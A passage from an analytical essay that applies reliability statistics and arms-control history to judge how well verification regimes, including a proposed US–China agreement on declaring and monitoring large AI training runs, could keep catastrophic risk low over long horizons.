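Something similar happened in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. American opponents of a ban could correctly point out that a large underground cavity would muffle an explosion, but nobody knew how hard it would be to hide a test this way in secret. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

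If Daley is right, better detection could increase the total hazard. Suppose a new monitoring system cuts the hazard under an agreement from 0.2% to 0.02% a century, but disputes over spying raise the share of time without an agreement from 1% to 3%. If the hazard without an agreement is 20% a century, the average hazard would rise from about 0.4% to 0.6% a century.

Daley doesn't estimate how strong the effect is, and he accepts that satellites and remote sensors can let states verify more while intruding less. The direction of the effect probably depends on what engineers choose to improve. He wants them to work on "filterability", the ability to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown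 that the methods would work across a whole verification regime against a determined government.

Daley also recommends that rivals test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and developed much of what became its verification system. The group's work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

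## Judging the remaining risk from the record

About 80 years have passed since the first atomic bombs without an existential catastrophe. Over such a short time, a dangerous world will usually produce the same record as a safe one. A verification regime's first quiet decades therefore wouldn't prove that checking works, though its supporters could cite them as proof.

### What 80 quiet years rule out

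With a constant hazard of h a year, the chance of n clean years is (1 − h)ⁿ. By a common convention, statisticians reject any value of h that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, and since ln 0.05 is about −3, it is roughly

h = 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. For 80 years it gives an upper limit of about 3.8% a year, or 3.7% without the approximation, which compounds to 98% over a century. The record therefore rules out only hazards that would make catastrophe almost certain within a century.

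| Constant hazard per century | Chance of 80 clean years | Clean years needed to rule out anything higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 1,300 |
| 1% | 99.2% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 99.92% | 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.992% | 3 million |

Someone who started out thinking that a risk of 20% a century and a risk of 0.1% a century were equally likely should, after eighty years of survival, raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 54%.

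Engineers face the same problem with computers that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours on average before its first failure, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but we can't do the same for humanity because there is only one to observe.

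The 80 years also provide little evidence about newer dangers, as does humanity's much longer record of surviving natural hazards. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that predictions from past failures work only if the future resembles the period that produced the data. Most of the 80 years passed before anyone could engineer a dangerous pathogen or train a capable AI system.

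### What survival should do to an estimate

The rule of three ignores everything people know apart from the record. A Bayesian calculation includes it, by starting with a probability for each possible hazard and updating those probabilities as the clean years accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini work this out for software, and the same derivation applies to a constant hazard rate λ:

1. Describe prior beliefs about λ by a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The shape a and the rate b are positive numbers, and the average of λ is a/b.
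2. The chance of T clean years at rate λ is e^(−λT). Multiplying the prior by this gives a density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ).
3. That is another gamma distribution, with the same a, but with b + T in place of b. The estimated hazard rate is now a/(b + T).
4. The chance of surviving s more years is the average of e^(−λs) over the updated distribution, which is

((b + T)/(b + T + s))^a.

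In effect, b is the number of imaginary clean years that a person adds to the record. For an observer with no particular prior beliefs, Littlewood and Strigini treat all failure rates as equally likely, which means setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes T/(T + s), so a system that has run for any length of time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. After 80 clean years, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving another 80 years and a 0.8% chance of surviving another 100 centuries.

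Stronger prior beliefs give a better forecast, but most of the confidence then comes from those beliefs. For example, Littlewood and Strigini find that engineers who have tested a program for only a thousand hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million hours only if they had already given it nearly a 50% chance of lasting that long.

The estimated hazard a/(b + T) keeps falling as long as nothing goes wrong, but only in proportion to 1/T, which is too slow to pass the finite-sum test. For any values of a, b and T, the chance of surviving s more years tends to zero as s grows. Even after a million years without a catastrophe, an observer with a gamma prior would have to conclude that one was eventually certain.

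### Leaving room for a hazard of zero

This conclusion follows from the prior, which spreads all its probability over positive constant hazards. If people also give some probability to a hazard of exactly zero, a clean record can raise that probability. With p for the prior probability of zero and the gamma distribution for the rest, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe after T clean years is

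p/[p + (1 − p)(b/(b + T))^a].

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a similar result for software that may contain no faults. If the software has never failed, then as the number of future tasks grows, the guaranteed chance that it will handle them all levels off at the lowest probability of being fault-free that the evidence allows, rather than falling to zero.

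The table uses an illustrative prior with a = 1 and b = 500 years, which puts the average hazard close to 20% a century. The last column starts with a 10% probability that the hazard is zero.

| Clean years so far | Estimated hazard for the next century, no weight on zero | Chance of surviving forever, no weight on zero | Chance of surviving forever, 10% weight on zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0 | 10% |
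| 80 | 15% | 0 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 0 | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 99.6% |

The same reasoning applies to hazards that are above zero now but fall fast enough for their sum over time to be finite. A path with a 65% chance of permanent survival would add 65% of its probability to the total.

The initial 10% must be based on something other than the record. For software, it might come from a mathematical proof or from a design simple enough to check completely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues recommend such claims in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, partly for systems that must never fail in their lifetime. For a verification regime, the equivalent would be a reason to expect either that the danger will end, for example because a defence makes the forbidden weapon useless, or that inspection will keep improving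 faster than evasion.

Inspectors have certainly missed violations, and in Salako and Muhammad's model a single failure rules out a faultless system, no matter how many successes there are. A permanent exit from the time of perils therefore depends on changes that have yet to happen.

Clean results may also depend on one another. Fifty annual visits to the same declared building, for example, may provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than fifty. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies assessors who suspect that each test's outcome depends on the last. In one of its examples, a long enough run of successes undermines confidence that the failure rate is low. This doesn't happen if the assessors allow that the system may be faultless, but they still cannot tell whether it is faultless or the tests always agree.

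### A falling estimate is not a falling hazard

The estimated hazard in the table above falls while the true hazard stays constant, as in Ord's example of the Lindy effect. The record would look the same if inspectors were actually getting better each century.

The two cases call for different policies. If continued work is lowering the hazard, the decline will stop when the work stops. If only the estimate is falling, a government might mistake this for a real decline, credit its inspectors with it, decide that the job was done and cut their budget. The true hazard would then rise, but the estimate would keep falling with each quiet year until something went wrong.

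To tell the cases apart, people need evidence about causes, such as how often inspectors miss a staged violation now compared with 50 years ago.

### What inspectors can measure

Measuring the miss rate is far easier than waiting for catastrophes. With 0.4 attempts a century and a 5% chance of catastrophe after each undetected attempt, as in earlier examples, keeping the hazard to 0.1% a century requires a miss rate of at most 5%. By the rule of three, inspectors could show this with 95% confidence by catching all of about 60 staged violations. For a hazard of 0.01% a century, they would need to catch all of about 600.

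Sixty tests can take the place of 300,000 years because real attempts are rare. At 0.4 attempts a century, the regime would take 15,000 years to face 60. Butler and Finelli describe a similar exception to their own pessimism. A computer that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet their standard, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second.

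Inspectors who missed one staged violation would need to catch 92 out of 93 to support the same claim. They would fix the weakness and might want to restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier proof that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the past successes in the count and assume the fix changed nothing.

The tests also have to resemble what a government would do to cheat. A team that stages violations may be less inventive than a weapons programme with thousands of staff, and less willing to bribe or threaten people. So even catching every staged violation supports the 5% figure only for similar violations.

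The IAEA's planning figures have the same limitation. For its sampling of declared nuclear material, the agency has traditionally used detection probabilities of 90% (high), 50% (medium) and 20% (low), with the higher goals generally for material that is easier to turn into a bomb. These goals determine how many items inspectors check. Suppose a store has N containers and a state would have to tamper with d of them to remove enough material for a weapon. If inspectors check n at random, each altered container escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. To keep that chance down to β, inspectors need

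n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

If ten of 200 containers have been altered, inspectors would have to check about 41 for a 90% chance of detecting at least one of them, 14 for a 50% chance and 5 for a 20% chance. The calculation is sound, but it applies only to material the state has declared, in places the inspectors visit.

### Iraq and the Soviet Union

Iraq avoided that kind of inspection by building elsewhere. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with large electromagnets. The inspectors reported no violation. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying the equipment away, and in July Iraq admitted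 enriching uranium. The work had gone unconfirmed for about nine years. Iraq did not admit making biological weapons until July 1995, after four years of the most intrusive inspections any country had faced.

The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme for longer. It was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, and was already building a network of supposedly civilian laboratories to develop the weapons the treaty banned. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

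In Iraq, inspectors missed the programme. The Soviet case is evidence about foreign intelligence rather than inspection, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Neither case is enough to calculate a miss rate, which would require knowing how many violations inspectors caught or deterred as well as how many they missed.

Historians can count only the violations that have been discovered. This makes detection look better than it is, because they never count a programme that stayed secret until its government closed it. It also makes violations look rarer in recent years than in earlier ones. If discovery takes 15 years on average and is equally likely in every year, only 28% of the violations that began five years ago will be known today.

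A method from ecology could help estimate how many violations inspectors miss. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists mark one catch, release it and count how many marked fish turn up in the next. For treaties, the first catch would be the violations inspectors found, and the second could be those that became known for unrelated reasons, such as a lost war or a revolution. If, for illustration, eight programmes came to light in this second way and inspectors had already found five of them, the estimated miss rate would be 3 in 8. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The method also assumes that the two kinds of discovery are independent. A state that can silence its own scientists is probably good at deceiving inspectors too, which would make the estimate too low.

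The number of attempts is just as hard to establish. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four well-documented violations, by Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union in the 1980s, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. It grants that a sample made up entirely of violations may be skewed, but adds that agreements nobody ever violated are "rare indeed" in the past century. If so, 0.4 attempts a century is a reasonable estimate only for the most dangerous violations, and most of the cases historians can count are milder.

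Their Soviet case also shows that a high detection rate may not deter violations. American negotiators had thought an illegal early-warning radar very unlikely because it would be so easy to see. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk anyway. Koch and colleagues believe it did so because it expected a response it could tolerate.

No inspection can measure the last factor, the chance that a successful violation ends in catastrophe. If that chance were 50% instead of 5%, the hazard would be ten times as high, and 60 perfect tests would not reveal the mistake.

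### Limits from engineering

Engineers have tried several ways around the shortage of evidence. One is to track how quickly a system improves and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs, using the failure rate after each repair. Even if the trend held, finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Another approach is to test each part separately and multiply the failure probabilities. In one of their examples, each of several programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of tests would most likely show no joint failure. The tests would then seem to support the designers' estimate, even though the system was about a thousand times less reliable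 than they believed.

A third is to trust a method because it has always worked. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule given earlier for a completely unknown hazard, which puts the chance of failure next time at 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. Ten successful treaties with no failures would leave about an 8% chance that the next one fails, and the actual record of arms control is worse than that.

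Assessors need even more tests if they claim only the prior beliefs they actually hold. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks without failing. If the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only how much probability falls in each of three broad ranges, and then assumes the worst case within them, the number rises to about 40,000 or more.

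Some regulators have responded by limiting how reliable anyone may claim a system is. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear plants never let designers assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. A verification regime could adopt a similar rule. The rule would still allow the miss rate in the example above, which needs to be only 5%, but it would stop negotiators from relying on a calculated miss rate of one in a million.

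### When the reasoning may be wrong

Every estimate of a tiny risk also depends on the argument behind it. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives only the probability of X if A is true, whereas people need

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw.

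The chance that a paper contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. "Probing the Improbable" cites an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious errors also occur when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because their model had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. A safety report for an American particle collider overlooked that people can only observe a planet that has survived, and the collider ran for five years before anyone noticed the error.

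Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, nearly any correction will raise it, even though a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower. They apply the argument to themselves too, concluding that even someone who is 90% sure that Ord and colleagues are wrong should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

For a verification regime, the effect of a possible error in the assessment depends on the time horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful assessment puts the hazard at 0.01% a century, but there is a 5% chance that it missed something important and the hazard is really 2%. The estimate for the next century rises to 0.11%, about eleven times the original. Compounding that average over 1,000 centuries would give a 33% chance of survival, but weighting the two possibilities separately, as in earlier examples, gives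 95% of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 86%.

Still, however low the assessed hazard is, the chance of survival can't stay above 95% as the horizon grows. In this example, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is just under 95%, which already falls short of the 99% standard. Meeting that standard would require a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If each argument had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be 1 in 400.

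### How much depends on the assumed shape

Because records are short and arguments fallible, estimates of the remaining risk often depend on choices that the evidence cannot settle, and researchers have made those choices in many ways. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed the methods behind 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard.

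Extending a curve from small disasters to large ones is one such choice. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal fits a line to data on terrorist attacks and extends it to human extinction, which gives a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. The data cover three orders of magnitude, and the line extends seven beyond them. A very slight curve in the line would change the answer about a thousandfold.

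Prior beliefs can have just as large an effect. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) ask how likely a civilization is to become long-lived, given that we find ourselves in a young one. In two of their examples, half of all civilizations survive each threat, and the number of threats is unknown. The examples use different priors for that number, which give nearly the same chance of survival at first and differ mainly in how quickly they rule out very large numbers of threats. After the same evidence, one gives a 2% chance of long-term survival and the other about 4 in a million. The method depends on a disputed assumption about how to reason from one's own existence, and Gerig and his colleagues disagree about it among themselves.

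Sepulveda-Jimenez has tested this dependence directly by asking how likely civilization is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years under three different structures for the hazard. The first is a time of perils. In the second, several risks compete as civilization moves between states. In the third, the hazard depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop. All three use the same kinds of evidence, namely the survival-based limit on natural extinction risk and forecasts of extinction by 2100 from a large forecasting tournament.

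The models' median estimates range from about 1% to about 49%. The gap between models is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes nearly all of it to the choice of model structure. The forecasts are of limited help because they concern extinction while the models concern collapse, and the data provide almost no evidence of how the two are related. Only the natural background rate has a firm empirical basis, and verification cannot change that part of the risk.

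Spread evenly over ten centuries, a 1% risk is a hazard of 0.1% a century, and a 49% risk is a hazard of 6.5%. If those hazards continued, humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries would be 90% at the lower hazard and about 1 in 800 at the higher. Because the verdict on a regime can depend this heavily on the choice of model, an honest assessment should give the result for each plausible model, with the reasons for believing it.

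## A full assessment worked through: an agreement on large AI training runs

Daley's example of a US–China agreement is specific enough to assess in full. Each country would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covered. Runs above that threshold would be illegal only if the developer hid them or refused monitoring. AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters would keep records that reveal any tampering. A joint technical body would compare those records with inventories of chips, and could ask to visit a site if it found a mismatch.

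This would give each side warning of what the other was building without limiting what either could build. Daley thinks both might want such warning if neither expects a short lead in AI to become permanent. If the side in the lead did expect a permanent advantage, it would have little reason to join.

Such an agreement does not remove every danger, because a declared run can still produce a dangerous model. The calculations below cover only undeclared runs and the years without an agreement. The main standard is a 90% chance of surviving 100 centuries, which allows a hazard of about 0.1% a century. The weaker standard is a 50% chance of surviving as long.

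### What inspectors would have to establish

Inspectors would have to meet all four goals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from confirming what developers declare to ruling out hidden clusters. How hard this is depends on the threshold of computation at which monitoring or licensing would begin. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, with thresholds ranging from 10²² to 10²⁵ operations. The lowest comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances in AI. A low threshold stays useful for longer as the computation needed for dangerous capabilities falls, but it brings many more sites under inspection.

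Finding hidden clusters is the task examined in *How to Catch a GPU* that is most likely to become impossible as those needs fall. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Only one company builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and three produce the necessary memory. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. Because old chips eventually wear out, the danger from hidden chips would then be closer to a transition risk than a permanent one.

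Inspectors also have to find an undeclared run before it ends. Daley warns that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Large runs now take months, which gives inspectors more time. If a run lasts 90 days and inspectors check each site at random times, once every 30 days on average, they have a 95% chance of checking the site at least once during the run.

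The deadline for detection can change too. In the pause that Gan models, a follower that secretly resumed work 12 months in would catch up 8.6 months later. Inspectors who took ten months to find the work would be too late, even though a one-year deadline was adequate when the pause began. The parties would therefore need to revise the detection deadline regularly.

### Which checks are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification. Three use hardware and three depend on people.

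| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software, which can keep signed records of their work | Versions exist, but a capable government could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still need suitable taps and reliable ways to analyse the data |
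| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate a site's total computing, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared work | Needs better estimates, tamper-proof enclosures and clusters that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and has precedents, but its effectiveness is also unclear |
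| National intelligence | Each government uses its own agencies to look for violations | Already in use, but third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and concludes that governments could eventually be confident in such a system. It offers a plausible remedy for every problem it identifies. But it predicts that the hardware layers will remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress, and it gives no miss rates for any layer.

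Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar judgement in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They say the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research, but inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its computations could probably be ready for existing chips in less than two years. Engineers could also limit the flow of data in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips could run models for users but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

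They still think it is hard to prove that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Repeating a sample of the work requires a computing cluster that both governments trust, which they call "a tall order". They remain hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. But if Coe and Vaynman are right about why arms control is rare, access is what rivals are least willing to grant. An agreement signed soon would have to rely most on intrusive inspection when the two sides had the least practice in protecting their secrets from it.

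### What governments have done so far

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have announced no agreement to declare or monitor training runs, and no joint test of the technology. At a September summit, they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold AI talks in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the talks would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

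The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, the two had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how this will work.

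Interest in the technology is growing outside these talks. In July, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches to checking commitments, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It says the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

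*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute used chip security features to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The trial shows the basic method can work between willing partners, but using it against a government that wants to cheat would be much harder.

### The inputs and results

Since nobody has measured how well such a regime would work, all the inputs are illustrative. The early regime has three weak layers and breaks down about as often as the earlier example's 50-year agreement with five-year gaps. The mature regime has six better layers and faces fewer attempts.

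| Input | Early regime | Mature regime |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted violations per century | 5 | 2 |
| Number of layers | 3 | 6 |
| Miss rate of each layer | 30% | 10% |
| Fraction of misses that are shared | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a successful violation ends in catastrophe | 5% | 5% |
| Share of time without an agreement | 9.1% | 1% |
| Hazard without an agreement, per century | 20% | 20% |

The total hazard has two parts:

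hazard = attempts × combined miss rate × chance of catastrophe + share of time outside × hazard rate outside.

The combined miss rate comes from the beta-factor model. For the early regime it is (0.9 × 0.3)³ + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 5%. Missed violations therefore add 5 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1.2% a century. At the continuous rate of 0.223, the years outside the agreement add 2.0%, as in the earlier example. The total is about 3.3%. (The number of attempts is an average over all years, so it needs no correction for time outside the agreement.)

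In the mature regime, missed violations add 0.05% a century and gaps add 0.22%, for a total of 0.27%. An improving regime starts at the same level, but both parts then halve every century. The table also includes a version in which only detection improves.

| Regime | Hazard at the start, per century | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.3% | 4% | practically 0 | 0 |
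| Mature | 0.27% | 76% | 6–7% | 0 |
| Mature, only detection improves | 0.27% | 80% | 11% | 0 |
| Improving | 0.27% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

### The early regime is a reprieve

The early regime would cut the hazard to about a seventh of its level without an agreement. That is a large gain, but the chance of survival would still fall to 90% after only about three centuries. Over 100 centuries, the regime is a reprieve by either standard.

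Its inputs may also be too optimistic. The three layers that could start soonest (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) all depend partly on people who know about a violation and are willing and able to reveal it. A government could weaken all three at once by controlling its own staff. If 30% of their misses were shared instead of 10%, the total hazard would rise to 4.5% a century and the chance of surviving 100 centuries would fall to about 1%.

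The agreement might also last much less than 50 years. In Gan's main example, a pause in AI development remains worthwhile to both countries for only 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If an agreement lasted 31.8 months and took five years to restore, the world would spend 65% of its time without one. These gaps alone would then add 14.6% a century to the risk.

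Daley's agreement might last longer than a pause, because declaring training runs requires less of both countries than stopping them. The countries would still have disputes about who was responsible for a violation. An undeclared run might be the work of a customer, a cloud company or the government itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own computers or territory. If they failed to report one, inspectors could suspect them of being involved. Without a rule like this, one company's breach could end an agreement that both governments meant to keep.

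However, the early regime would almost meet the 90% standard if other protections replaced it after three centuries and kept the hazard at 0.01% a century.

### The mature regime passes only the weaker standard

The mature regime gives a 76% chance of surviving 100 centuries, so for that horizon it is an exit by the even-chance standard but not by the 90% standard. Over 1,000 centuries it is a reprieve by both. Better detection could not change either result, because even perfect inspection would leave the 0.22% risk per century that comes from gaps, which limits the chance of surviving 100 centuries to 80%.

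Making the agreement more durable would help much more. If gaps became half as common each century and detection stayed the same, the chance of surviving 100 centuries would be 95%.

Assessors would struggle to confirm that a regime was this good. To support a combined miss rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence, inspectors would have to catch all of about 600 staged violations, which is feasible if the tests are realistic. The share of time spent outside the agreement contributes most to the hazard and is much harder to confirm. If each gap lasts five years, a 1% share means one breakdown every 500 years. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate from the record would take 1,500 years without a breakdown.

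The danger from legal training runs also matters at this level. If declared runs added 0.5% to the risk each century, humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries would fall from 76% to 46%, even though verification was no worse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also notes that proving compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule prevents the harm.

### What a permanent exit would require

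The improving regime is a permanent exit. By the halving-time rule, its total future risk is 0.0027/ln 2, or about 0.4%, so there is a 99.6% chance of never suffering a catastrophe from the dangers it covers.

A regime's starting hazard matters less than whether that hazard keeps falling. If both parts of the early regime's hazard halved every century, humanity would have a 95% chance of lasting forever. Under the mature regime, the chance would be 96% if the hazard halved only once every ten centuries.

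Keeping this up would be difficult. After ten halvings, the combined miss rate would have to be about 1 in 200,000 if the number of attempts and the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. Inspectors would have to catch about 600,000 staged violations in a row to support that figure. If the gaps stayed five years long and equally dangerous, the agreement could break down no more than about once every 500,000 years, which no plausible treaty could achieve.

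The years without an agreement could instead become safer, which is a less demanding condition. If the share of time outside an agreement stayed at 1%, the hazard during those years would have to halve ten times, from 20% per century to about 0.02%. That could happen if defences made hidden AI systems so much less dangerous that being without an agreement added little risk.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* supports this interpretation. It says that verification probably can't prevent violations indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving, and that societies will eventually need defensive measures. Verification could help governments understand the newest AI capabilities and use them for defence before they spread. It could also buy more time if governments slowed the production of AI hardware. On this view, verified cooperation probably won't last forever, so its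 success in ending the time of perils depends on whether other protections are ready when it fails.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the new total hazard per century.

| Change | Early regime (3.3%) | Mature regime (0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the time outside the agreement, or the hazard rate during it | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Halve each layer's miss rate | 2.5% | 0.25% |
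| Halve the number of attempts, or the chance that a success ends in catastrophe | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| Double the number of layers | 2.8% | 0.27% |
| Halve the shared fraction of misses | 3.0% | 0.25% |

In both regimes, the length of time spent outside the agreement and the danger during that time matter most. Extra layers help the early regime but make almost no difference to the mature one, where shared failures already account for nearly all the misses.

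An input also deserves more attention if nobody knows its value. The hazard without an agreement could easily be much higher or lower than 20% a century. If it were 2%, the mature regime would give a 93% chance of surviving 100 centuries and pass the stricter standard. If it were 50%, the chance of surviving would be 48%. The chance that a successful violation ends in catastrophe is just as uncertain. If that were 50% instead of 5%, the mature regime would give a 49% chance of surviving.

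Over long horizons, the most influential input is whether both parts of the hazard keep falling. After that, the order is roughly:

1. the share of time without an agreement and the hazard during it;
2. the chance that a successful violation ends in catastrophe;
3. the miss rate of each layer and the number of attempts;
4. the fraction of misses that layers share;
5. the number of layers.

The fourth and fifth items would swap places for a regime with only a few weak layers. The order also depends on shared failures being accidental. If a government could find and exploit a shared weakness at will, shared failures would rank close to the top.

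This order differs from that of much current research, which concentrates on sensors, chips and other means of detection. That work is necessary because the early regime has too few good layers. But negotiators could reduce the hazard more by agreeing on how to respond to alarms and how to keep monitoring going during a dispute.

### Signs that the hazard is approaching a floor

An assessor can't observe the hazard directly, and years without a catastrophe reveal little. Several things that inspectors and governments can measure would show that improvement was stopping:

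- **Tests stop improving.** Inspectors miss the same share of staged violations as they did decades earlier, or keep catching only familiar types while new ones succeed as often as before.
- **Layers fail together.** Different layers keep missing the same staged violations. If the shared fraction stays the same while each layer's own miss rate stops falling, new layers will not help for long.
- **Warnings come too late.** The time needed to detect an undeclared run stays the same while the time left to respond gets shorter.
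- **The threshold stays fixed.** Developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computation each year, but the agreement still covers only runs above the original limit.
- **The inventory gets worse.** Inspectors can account for a smaller share of the world's AI chips than before.
- **Suspensions don't get rarer, shorter or safer.** Each dispute takes as long to settle as the last, and stopping the agreement remains just as dangerous. In the mature regime this would put a floor near 0.22% a century under the hazard, even if detection became perfect.
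- **Access shrinks as demands for proof grow.** This is the feedback loop that Daley describes, and it could make the agreement more likely to collapse while the instruments were improving.
- **Defences fall behind.** Governments renew the agreement repeatedly, but a hidden AI system would do as much damage as when they first signed it.

One of these signs could be temporary, and an assessor should expect some uneven progress. The last sign would be the most serious if it persisted, because the agreement would then have to stay in force indefinitely.
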